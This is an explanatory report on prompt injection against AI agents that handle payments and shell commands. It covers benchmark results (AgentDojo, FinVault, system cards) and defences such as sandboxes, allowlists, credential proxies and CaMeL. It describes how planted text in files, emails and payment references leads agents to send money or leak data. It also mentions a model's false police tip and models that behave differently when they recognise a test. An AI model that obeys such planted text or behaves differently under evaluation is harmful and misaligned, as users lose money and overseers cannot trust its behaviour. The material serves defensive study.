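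| Ordinary bank transfer | Sometimes. The bank may be able to cancel a transfer it hasn't processed yet, and can ask for a completed one back. | The recipient may refuse or may have emptied the account |
| Instant bank transfer | Rarely. The bank can only ask for the money back. | The recipient can spend the money within seconds |
| Cryptocurrency | Only if the recipient returns it, or if someone with control over the asset freezes it. | Nobody can cancel a confirmed transaction |

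Cards offer the best protection because card networks have a built-in procedure for disputes, and a merchant who loses a dispute has to repay the money. The customer has a strong case if the agent paid a fraudster who never supplied anything. But if the agent ordered a television in the wrong size from an honest shop, a refund depends on the shop's returns policy.

Bank transfers have no equivalent procedure for a payment that results from the customer's own instructions. Thoelcke (2026) explains in *Banks Say You Authorized It* that US federal rules protect people when someone steals money from their accounts, but not when a scammer tricks them into sending it. A payment by an agent fits neither case neatly, because the customer authorised the agent but not the payment. Who bears that loss is a separate legal question.

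Instant transfers remove the delay that makes some ordinary transfers recoverable. In the European scheme, for example, the money is supposed to arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. A customer who sees the agent make a mistake and calls the bank at once is too late to stop the payment, although the money may still be in the recipient's account. Agents make this worse because they can send payments faster than a person can read the notifications.

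With cryptocurrency, the payer usually has no bank to call. According to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026), Bankr's agent told a customer whose balances had fallen to zero during the May breach that nobody could reverse the transactions. As CryptoSlate wrote of the Grok case, recovery then depends on the other party, public pressure or the police. The companies behind some cryptocurrencies can freeze tokens, and so can an exchange that holds a thief's account, but thieves know this and move quickly. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, by the law firm Travers Smith, describes attackers who took assets from the trading platform Drift in 31 rapid withdrawals and soon moved them to another blockchain to launder them.

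The payment method matters because it determines whether a user can dispute a charge. The site selling the fake licence that Zscaler found accepted both cards and cryptocurrency, and a user could dispute the $3 payment only if the agent had made it by card. The difference is trivial for $3, but it would not be for Grok's 3 billion tokens or Lobstar Wilde's 52 million. Both of those agents had access to everything in a wallet and used a form of payment that nobody could reverse. If either had used a card with a $100 limit, it could have lost at most $100, and the user could have disputed the charge.

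Even a reversible payment stays lost if nobody notices it before the deadline for disputing it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false police tip, and many people check their card statements no more carefully. Blue41 warns that a compromised assistant may leave out information it would normally display, so an agent that summarizes someone's statements could omit the payment that most needs to be disputed. The bank's own list of transactions doesn't pass through a model and takes a minute to read.

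## How often attacks succeed in tests

The theft from Grok's wallet shows that planted text can make an agent send money, but it doesn't show how often agents obey such text, because nobody knows how many planted instructions they have read and ignored. Researchers therefore attack agents in simulations, where they can count both successes and failures. They report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

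### How a test works

Suppose researchers want to test an agent that pays bills. They build a simulated bank with invented accounts and give the agent tools for reading files and sending payments. The user's task is to pay a rent bill of 800.00 that is stored in a file. The researchers add an instruction to the file to pay someone else. When the agent has finished, a short program inspects the simulated account:

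```python
task_done = any(p.payee == "Landlord" and p.amount == 800
                for p in payments)
attack_worked = any(p.payee == "Attacker" for p in payments)
```

The program checks the payments rather than the agent's final message, because the message may report a payment the agent never made or omit one it did make.

The security and task scores can come out in any combination. If the agent pays both the landlord and the attacker, the user gets the expected result and has little reason to investigate. If it pays nobody, it resists the attack but fails the user's task. An agent that refuses every request would get a perfect security score, so an attack success rate means little without the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks.

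AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests agents in four simulated settings: an office with email, a calendar and stored files; a bank with accounts and transactions; a travel-booking service; and a workplace chat system (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Many researchers still build on it. It offers more than 900 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's goal. AgentDojo plants the attacker's text where an outsider could really have put it, such as in the body of an email, and surrounds it with realistic content. It also checks whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal when the user openly asks for it, because a model too weak to make a transfer would otherwise look secure.

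*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes InjecAgent, another test from 2024, as the first systematic study of how outside content endangers agents with tools. It compares InjecAgent with AgentDojo and finds that only AgentDojo has tasks that take several steps and follows each one through to its result. This matters because an agent may read a planted instruction early and act on it much later, or start a payment the attacker requested and then fail to complete it.

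### A test with financial rules

FinVault, published in January 2026, is a test for agents that do a financial company's work, such as lending, handling insurance or checking for money laundering. Yang and colleagues built it because general tests left out many features of real financial work, including permission checks, quotas and audit records. It has 31 scenarios drawn from real regulatory cases, each with a database that the agent can change. An attack counts as successful only if it has a visible effect on the simulated business.

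Each scenario contains three to five weaknesses, for a total of 107. Breaches of regulations make up 35% of them and fraudulent approvals 28%. The rest involve bypassing permissions, leaking information and hiding violations from auditors. Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote an initial attack for each weakness, language models generated variations, and security experts checked the results.

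The researchers used eight techniques against every weakness, for a total of 856 attacks. Two are forms of prompt injection, and four are forms of jailbreaking, such as asking the model to play a role or to treat the request as hypothetical. The last two, impersonating someone in authority and appealing to the agent's sympathy, are also used in frauds against bank staff. The researchers also wrote 107 legitimate requests to measure how often a defence would block honest customers.

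They tested ten models, none of them newer than January 2026:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, all scenarios | Attacks that succeeded, payment scenarios | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 36.6% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 41.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
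| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 17.9% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

More than seven times as many attacks succeeded against Qwen3-Max as against Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeded more often in insurance (65.2%), where the agent has more room for judgement, than in lending (41.3%).

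No technique was best against every model. Disguising the request with an encoding worked in 46.7% of attempts on Seed-1.6-Flash but only 9.3% on Gemini-Flash-Preview. Role playing was more consistent. Among the seven weakest models, it was the most successful technique or tied for it against four, and came within one percentage point of the best against the other three. It succeeded about three times as often as encodings against Gemini-Flash-Preview, so a test that used only encodings would have understated that model's risk.

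The figures in the table are for models with a basic prompt. The researchers also tried adding a guard model, which classifies text as safe or risky. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and none gave robust protection. Better detection came with more false alarms, and the guards consistently missed attacks that used role playing or orders to override the rules. This is not very surprising, because a request to approve an insurance claim looks harmless by itself, and only the company's rules and the facts of the claim can show that the agent should refuse it. False alarms are also a problem for a bank, since a guard that wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate requests would stop 500 in every 10,000.

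FinVault is weaker evidence about a personal assistant that reads the reference on a stranger's payment. Several of its techniques, such as emotional appeals and requests that escalate step by step, better suit a dishonest loan applicant who can talk to the agent directly than someone who can only leave a short note for it to find.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more than 93% of FinVault's attacks, but for 26% of the weaknesses, at least one of the eight techniques worked. An attacker needs only one success, so the success rate per attempt can make an agent seem safer than it is.

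If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. If a developer cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%. This reduction helps much more when each attempt costs money or risks discovery than when the attacker can send emails for almost nothing.

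Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overestimates how many weaknesses the attacks exploited in FinVault. For Haiku, it predicts that eight techniques with an average success rate of 6.7% would exploit 43% of the weaknesses, but they exploited 26%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it predicts 46%, but the actual figure was 21%.

The main reason is that some targets are easier than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against half of the agents and never succeed against the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 300 attempts on each agent, the attacker has broken into about 50% of them, not 95%. Further attempts achieve almost nothing because nearly all the remaining agents are ones the attacks never work on.

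The number of attempts an attacker makes can also change which model looks safer. Haiku had a lower success rate per attack than Sonnet, but Sonnet's failures were concentrated in fewer weaknesses. On these figures, a bank might prefer Haiku if it expects one careless attempt and Sonnet if it expects a persistent attacker, though the differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the wording, so the fiftieth attempt may have a better chance than the first. The formula would then underestimate the danger, because it assumes that p stays the same. It would overestimate the danger if the agent's owner noticed the early attempts and blocked the sender.

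The calculation is simpler when an attacker tries once on each of many people. If 10,000 agents read a planted instruction and each has a 1% chance of obeying, the average number of victims is 100, whether or not the agents' responses are independent. Dependence affects how much the number varies around that average. If all the agents run on the same model, a wording that works on one will probably work on many others, so an attacker might get no victims with most messages and thousands with one.

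### Attacks that software improves

FinVault's attacks were prepared in advance, but Hofer and colleagues studied automated methods that adjust the planted text according to how the agent responds. They tested these methods on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and on OpenAI's GPT-5, using 80 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo's four settings, including banking.

One attack method, which required access to the target model's internal numbers, succeeded in 24.1% of attacks on Qwen3-4B. Another succeeded in 45.2%, even though it could only send the agent text and see what it did. It used a second language model to revise each attempt. Keeping a model's internal workings secret therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

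GPT-5 was much harder to attack. The better method succeeded about 5% of the time, but in 30% of cases at least one of four attempts worked. The two measures must count successes differently, because four attempts that each succeed 5% of the time would work at least once in no more than 20% of cases. Text that the researchers had refined on the small models didn't work on GPT-5. An attacker who wants to use these methods on a commercial model therefore has to refine the text on that model, which gives its provider a chance to notice.

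However, the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. Planted text refined across many tasks worked at least as well as text refined for a single task, and it still worked on tasks and settings that the researchers had not used to develop it. This makes the results more relevant to public web pages, whose authors can't know why an agent will visit.

The study also found that stronger models wrote more effective attacks, although some refused to write them because of their safety training. Better language models could therefore help attackers as well as defenders, and a test that uses an older model to write the attacks may underestimate the current risk.

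### What AI companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish attack success rates in their models' system cards. The rates differ considerably between agents that edit code, agents that browse the web and agents that call various other tools.

Attacks on coding agents have some of the lowest success rates. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) reports higher rates from later system cards, where attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 2.09% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.41% on Claude Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so its higher rate probably reflects stronger attacks or a harder test, not weaker resistance.

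The same card for Opus 4.6 gives much worse results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. With extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached 79% after eight and near certainty long before 200. About a fifth of the cases apparently resisted every attempt. For the rest, the low first-attempt rate understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

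Attack success rates changed most for browser agents during 2026. The April figures come from *Section 8*, published notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers the May system card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a later one.

| Model | Result for browser attacks | Account |
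|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | At least one success in 80.41% of environments | *Section 8* |
| Mythos Preview, April test | At least one success in 1 of 148 environments (0.68%), and none with safeguards | *Section 8* |
| Mythos Preview, May test | 5.9% of attempts without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5 | No success in 129 scenarios | The Decoder |

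Two cards give very different results for Mythos Preview. In April, attackers succeeded in fewer than 1% of environments, even though one successful attempt was enough for an environment to count. In May, 5.9% of individual attempts succeeded, although counting this way should produce a lower rate. Anthropic had probably changed the attacks or the environments, so rates from different cards can't safely be compared, even for the same model.

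No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, which is impressive, but the sample is limited. Even if the scenarios fairly represented what an agent meets on the web, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random from the same collection.

The security company Gray Swan runs a test of attacks on general tool use, which Anthropic cites in its system cards. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, and calls the model the company's most robust yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

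Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later that month. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when testers left off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Resisting planted text and refusing to help a malicious user are separate abilities, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

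OpenAI's reporting became more demanding during the year. VentureBeat noted that the April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The card gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while lower is better on Anthropic's measure, so readers comparing the two could easily mistake a good result for a bad one.

By August OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against the Sol version of GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests, indirect injections succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the other two versions, Terra and Luna. The indirect rate, which for Sol was about 75 times the direct rate, matters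 more to someone whose agent reads email. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra, its September model, as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol.

The evidence about Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, which sells security services and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Its *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, while an attacker tries to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. PromptArmor describes it as the only known test in which attacks have succeeded against the version called Gemini 4 Carbon.

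### Why test rates differ from real risk

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier for models to resist over time, because developers can train against it, but an attacker can look for an attack outside the set. The AI Now Institute's "Friendly Fire" attack, for example, made Claude Code with Opus 4.8 run a stranger's program, although attacks on that model succeeded about 2% of the time in Anthropic's own coding test. Milanov and Khlaaf needed only one attack that suited the job they had given the agent, not a high average success rate over many attacks.

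Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider this absence alongside findings about the model's awareness of being evaluated. The passage concerns alignment tests, but the same caution applies to a prompt injection success rate of zero.

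Other features of the tests exaggerate the danger. The attacker in Hofer and colleagues' study knows how the agent's system works, including its prompt templates and the format of its tools. In some tests the attacker even knows the user's exact request. Most criminals would have to guess these details. The planted text is also always somewhere the agent may read it during the task, whereas a real attacker first has to get it there.

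Simulated banks also have weaker safeguards than real ones. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds once the money leaves the simulated account. A real bank might ask for a code before paying someone new, hold an unusual transfer or recover the money afterwards. FinVault includes permission checks and compliance rules, but the agent being tested often makes the decisions those rules govern.

The tests estimate only how often an agent obeys a planted payment instruction that it has read. An attacker's success also depends on how often the instruction reaches an agent and how often the bank stops the payment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the instruction reaches one agent in 100, that an agent which reads it obeys 5% of the time, and that the bank stops half of the resulting payments. The attacker then gets money from one agent in 4,000 (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025). The chance of reaching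 the agent could be close to 100% if the attacker puts the instruction in the reference of a two-cent transfer to a customer whose assistant reads payment references. Even if the model is no better at resisting the instruction, users can reduce the attacker's success by keeping strangers' text away from the agent, and banks can reduce it by checking new payees.

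## Limiting what an agent can run and where its data can go

An agent that occasionally obeys planted text can still be safe enough for many jobs if its commands can't reach anything valuable. A coding agent's command may pass through five layers of protection. The model's training and any input filters affect whether the model generates the command. An allowlist or a person may then approve it. Once it runs, a sandbox limits the files and networks it can use, and the credentials it can reach determine what it can do on other systems.

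### Training and input filters

The first layer needs no setup and rarely interrupts the user. In Claude Code, for example, an automated probe examines web pages, files and tool results before the model reads them. If something looks like a prompt injection, Anthropic's software adds a warning to the context window. The model still reads the suspicious text, so the warning helps only if the model acts on it.

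A filter makes an attack harder because the attacker has to get past the filter as well as manipulate the model, according to Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). But attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published filters, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in security, because attackers look for the 1% that the filter misses. That standard is sensible for an agent with shell access, though harsh for one that can only read a calendar.

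Limits enforced outside the model can hold even when the model follows planted instructions. Suppose a README file contains text that leads the model to try to open a restricted folder. The operating system checks the folder's path against a list of permissions and doesn't read the README, so the planted text can't change its decision. Such a limit can still fail if it has a bug, if someone has set it too broadly, or if the harmful action falls within what it permits.

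The *Evaluation* offers some support for this. Its adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked each response before delivery, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Blocking a known secret is easier than most defensive tasks, though, because code can search for specific text, and harmful commands have no fixed wording to search for.

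OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates enforced controls, such as a block on unapproved destinations, from advisory checks, such as a second model that flags doubtful actions. It recommends never relying on an advisory check alone to prevent an action that must not happen automatically.

### Allowlists

An allowlist refuses every command that nobody thought to permit, which avoids the main weakness of the denylist in MS-Agent. It is only as narrow as its broadest entry, however. These are two rules of the kind that Claude Code users write for Bash, a common shell:

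```text
Bash(ls:*)        the agent may list files
Bash(python:*)    the agent may run any Python program
```

A rule that lets an agent run Python permits nearly everything that a full shell does, because a Python program can delete files, read keys and send data over the network.

Many users write rules like the second one. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for the shell. It reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. It also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

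Users widen their lists of allowed commands because a narrow list keeps stopping the agent. Even a narrow list leaves some risk, because commands that are harmless individually can do harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only search for and move files. Planted text could still get it to move private files to a public network drive.

### Human approval

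Software can ask the user to approve any command that no rule covers. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't prove users are careless.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the request. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

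Auto mode's classifier, a model that decides whether each action can proceed, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has a product to promote. Its data from real use supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

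The classifier is an advisory check in OpenAI's sense, and it makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode stopped all 720 injection attempts in the evaluation, but this is little evidence of how well its classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Codex's automatic reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on that model from 19.03% to 5.83%, although OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

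These results support asking people less often and giving them more information each time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those who rejected a plan presumably wanted a different approach, but they had at least read it. Plans also describe the work in ordinary language, whereas many shell commands, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, mean nothing to people who aren't computer experts.

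Compare two invented requests for the same action:

```text
Allow this command?  git push origin main

Publish 14 files from a private project on a public site?
The agent read a stranger's bug report before proposing this.
```

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends approval requests that show where untrusted data came from or who would newly gain access to private data. These details can give the user a reason to stop the action. OpenAI similarly recommends showing reviewers the action's effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Such requests help only if software can work out these facts without asking the model, since a deceived model might describe the action wrongly.

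### Sandboxing files and the network

Unlike an allowlist or a person, the operating system can control what a program does after it starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands that also restricts every program those commands start. These commands and programs can change files only in the current working folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list.

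The sandbox needs to restrict both network access and file access. If the network were open, a command could send out any keys it read. If commands could change any file, they could edit one that runs outside the sandbox, such as the `.zshrc` file described earlier, and get access to the network that way.

A file-reading task shows how this works under stricter settings. Suppose a user asks when the next meeting is, and the answer is in `meeting.txt`. The agent calls its shell tool with `cat meeting.txt`, and the surrounding software runs that command in a Docker container:

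```sh
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  -v "$PWD/notes:/work:ro" -w /work \
  alpine cat meeting.txt
```

The container is a minimal Linux system with no network connection. The only folder it shares with the user's machine is `notes`, and `ro` makes that folder read-only. By default, Docker doesn't pass the user's environment variables, which often hold keys, into a container. The command prints "Thursday, 3pm", the software adds this to the context window, and the agent answers the question.

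Suppose the file also contains a planted instruction to send the user's passwords to a website, and the model follows it. Its next command looks for a password file, but the container doesn't have one. A command to contact the website fails because the container has no network access, and a command to delete the notes fails because the folder is read-only. The same commands would fail if the model had generated them by mistake.

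The attacker can still influence the agent's answer, which might give the wrong time or include a misleading link. The container also restricts only the shell command. If the model runs in a company's data centre, the agent's software has already sent the file's text there, and an email tool running outside the container could send that text elsewhere.

A coding agent could do little work in this container, because it has to edit files and usually has to download packages. Allowing either makes some harm possible again. According to Claude Code's documentation, a sandbox with any network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and an agent with write access to a project can damage its code. The documentation also explains that the built-in sandbox, like the one in Codex, covers only shell commands, so the user has to run the whole of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to restrict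 the agent's other tools.

Anthropic's documentation states that isolation reduces the impact of a breach without eliminating the risk. This is more accurate than the company's original claim that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated".

Sandboxes can also make an agent more convenient to use. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission requests with a sandbox, because commands run inside it no longer needed approval. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure it for each new capability.

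### Keeping credentials out of reach

A sandboxed agent often must use an outside service, such as GitHub, that requires a password or access token. If the token is inside the sandbox, any program running there can use it and perhaps steal it.

The web version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox where the agent runs. Inside, Git, the program that exchanges code with GitHub, gets a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent tries to upload a change, the proxy checks the credential and the destination, including whether the branch is permitted. It attaches the real token and forwards the request only after these checks pass.

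OpenAI's guide recommends using short-lived credentials that work for only one task and service, and keeping longer-lived ones out of the context window. It describes a coding agent that can fix a bug and propose the change but has no permission to merge it into the finished product. If text in the project tells the agent to turn off a security test, the project's own rules can block that, though the agent may still propose a harmful change.

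This layer also helps when there is no attacker, because an agent that looks for another login after a refusal won't find one. But keeping a token secret doesn't prevent its misuse, because the proxy will forward harmful changes to the permitted branch as well as good ones. The company also has to build and maintain a proxy or similar service for each system the agent uses, and tasks that turn out to need wider access have to wait for someone to grant it.

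Stopping a misbehaving agent requires both ending its task and revoking its tokens, because tokens held by other services may remain valid after the task ends, and revoking them doesn't stop work already under way.

### CaMeL

If an agent is allowed to send email, none of these layers can reliably distinguish an email the user wanted from one the agent sends because it followed instructions in a stranger's text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, makes this distinction by tracking where each piece of data came from.

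It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Planted text therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can corrupt the data that the plan uses. For example, if the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in an email, planted text can make it return someone else's.

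CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and applies rules to the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
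4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written as a short program examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user writes, "Bob's address is in my last email. Remind him that we meet tomorrow at 3pm." The plan, adapted from an example by Willison, might be:

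```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find Bob's email address", email, output=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow at 3pm")
```

| Value | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | Whoever wrote to the user | Untrusted |
| `address` | Derived from `email` | Untrusted |
| The reminder's text | The user's request | Trusted |

A rule might let `send_email` run without approval only if the user already trusts the recipient. If planted text makes the quarantined model return a stranger's address, the interpreter stops and prompts the user for approval. It doesn't need to detect the attack, because it has a record that the address came from an email. But it will also stop for Bob's real address if Bob isn't on the user's trusted list, since the rule depends on where the address came from, not on whether it is correct.

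#### What the rules cost

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated bank. They gave it 16 tasks, three times each, with and without its rules, then added attacks. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which is similar in design.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted, in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without rules | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
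| CaMeL without rules | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with rules | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL with rules | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 432 of 432 |

With its rules on, CaMeL resisted every attack but completed only about half as many tasks as without them. The test had only 16 tasks, too few for precise estimates, but TypeGuard, which also tracks where data comes from, showed a similar drop. It completed 15 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's workplace chat setting without rules and 8 with them.

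Even without rules, CaMeL defends the agent by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. Garby and colleagues did not test an undefended agent, so the table shows the drawbacks of the rules, not of the whole design. The closest comparison is the test by Hofer and colleagues, in which the better attack method worked on GPT-5 about 5% of the time. But they used different attacks in four settings, so the gap between their result and CaMeL's can't show how much protection the design adds.

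Separating the two models already stops many attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that no sensible plan for the user's task would use. A plan to summarise transactions, for example, would not include a payment. The rules matter mostly for the other 47, where the plan already contains the tool the attacker wants.

The rules block useful work when a user wants the agent to act on outside text, for example by paying a bill in a file. Randori avoids this by letting the planner approve such a use of data before anything untrusted is read. Without this option, Randori completed 30 runs instead of 36 with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus.

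#### What CaMeL does not cover

Both successful attacks on Randori exploited that option. The user asked the agent to make a payment using the details in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false bill. CaMeL is not designed to prevent this attack. Tracking the data shows that the amount and payee came from the file, as the user requested, so detecting the fraud requires knowing what the bill should say.

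CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect a user who pastes in text containing a planted instruction. It cannot guarantee that a summary is accurate either, because the quarantined model may repeat whatever the attacker wrote.

Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret without copying it, for instance by doing one thing if a balance is above some figure and another if it isn't. CaMeL misses some of these cases. It also reruns failed plans using code that its tracking doesn't cover, which could reveal a secret piece by piece over many reruns. The researchers wrote their own interpreter, with computer-checked proofs that it has no leaks of the first kind as long as developers label the data sources correctly.

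CaMeL also checks only one tool call at a time. A security team might require an agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes, but checking a single call can't show whether it will. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a program that checks all the paths a plan could take before any tool runs. It can reject a bad plan and give the planner feedback on what to fix. Because it has to simplify loops, it sometimes rejects safe plans too.

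The planner's isolation is hardest to maintain when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. For example, CaMeL's planner has to plan a project's installation without seeing the README that gives the steps. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem at nearly every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the planner write a long plan with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. Manipulated data could still make it follow a harmful branch of its plan.

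Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that doesn't just add more AI, but he worries about leaving the rules to ordinary users. He finds them hard to think through himself, even after two decades in application security.

### Labels in working products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced a simpler form of this tracking, called FIDES, in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's software for developers. FIDES labels each item the agent reads as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. The agent's context takes the most restrictive labels of anything the agent has read so far, and software checks those labels before each tool call.

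For example, an agent that sorts bug reports may read a stranger's report and then a private file. Its context now contains both untrusted and private data, so FIDES blocks it from posting a public comment. By default, FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the main model, but the block works even if a developer turns that off and the model follows instructions planted in the report.

Microsoft also uses labels to prevent ordinary mistakes. In one example, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing sales figures, and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. The people who may read a reply based on both emails are those who could read each of them:

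{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send that reply to Marco without approval, even though nobody has attacked it.

GitHub has added experimental support for such labels to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, but only for selected tools. GitHub's MCP server can label content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. This rule is practical but imperfect, because private projects often include code copied from strangers.

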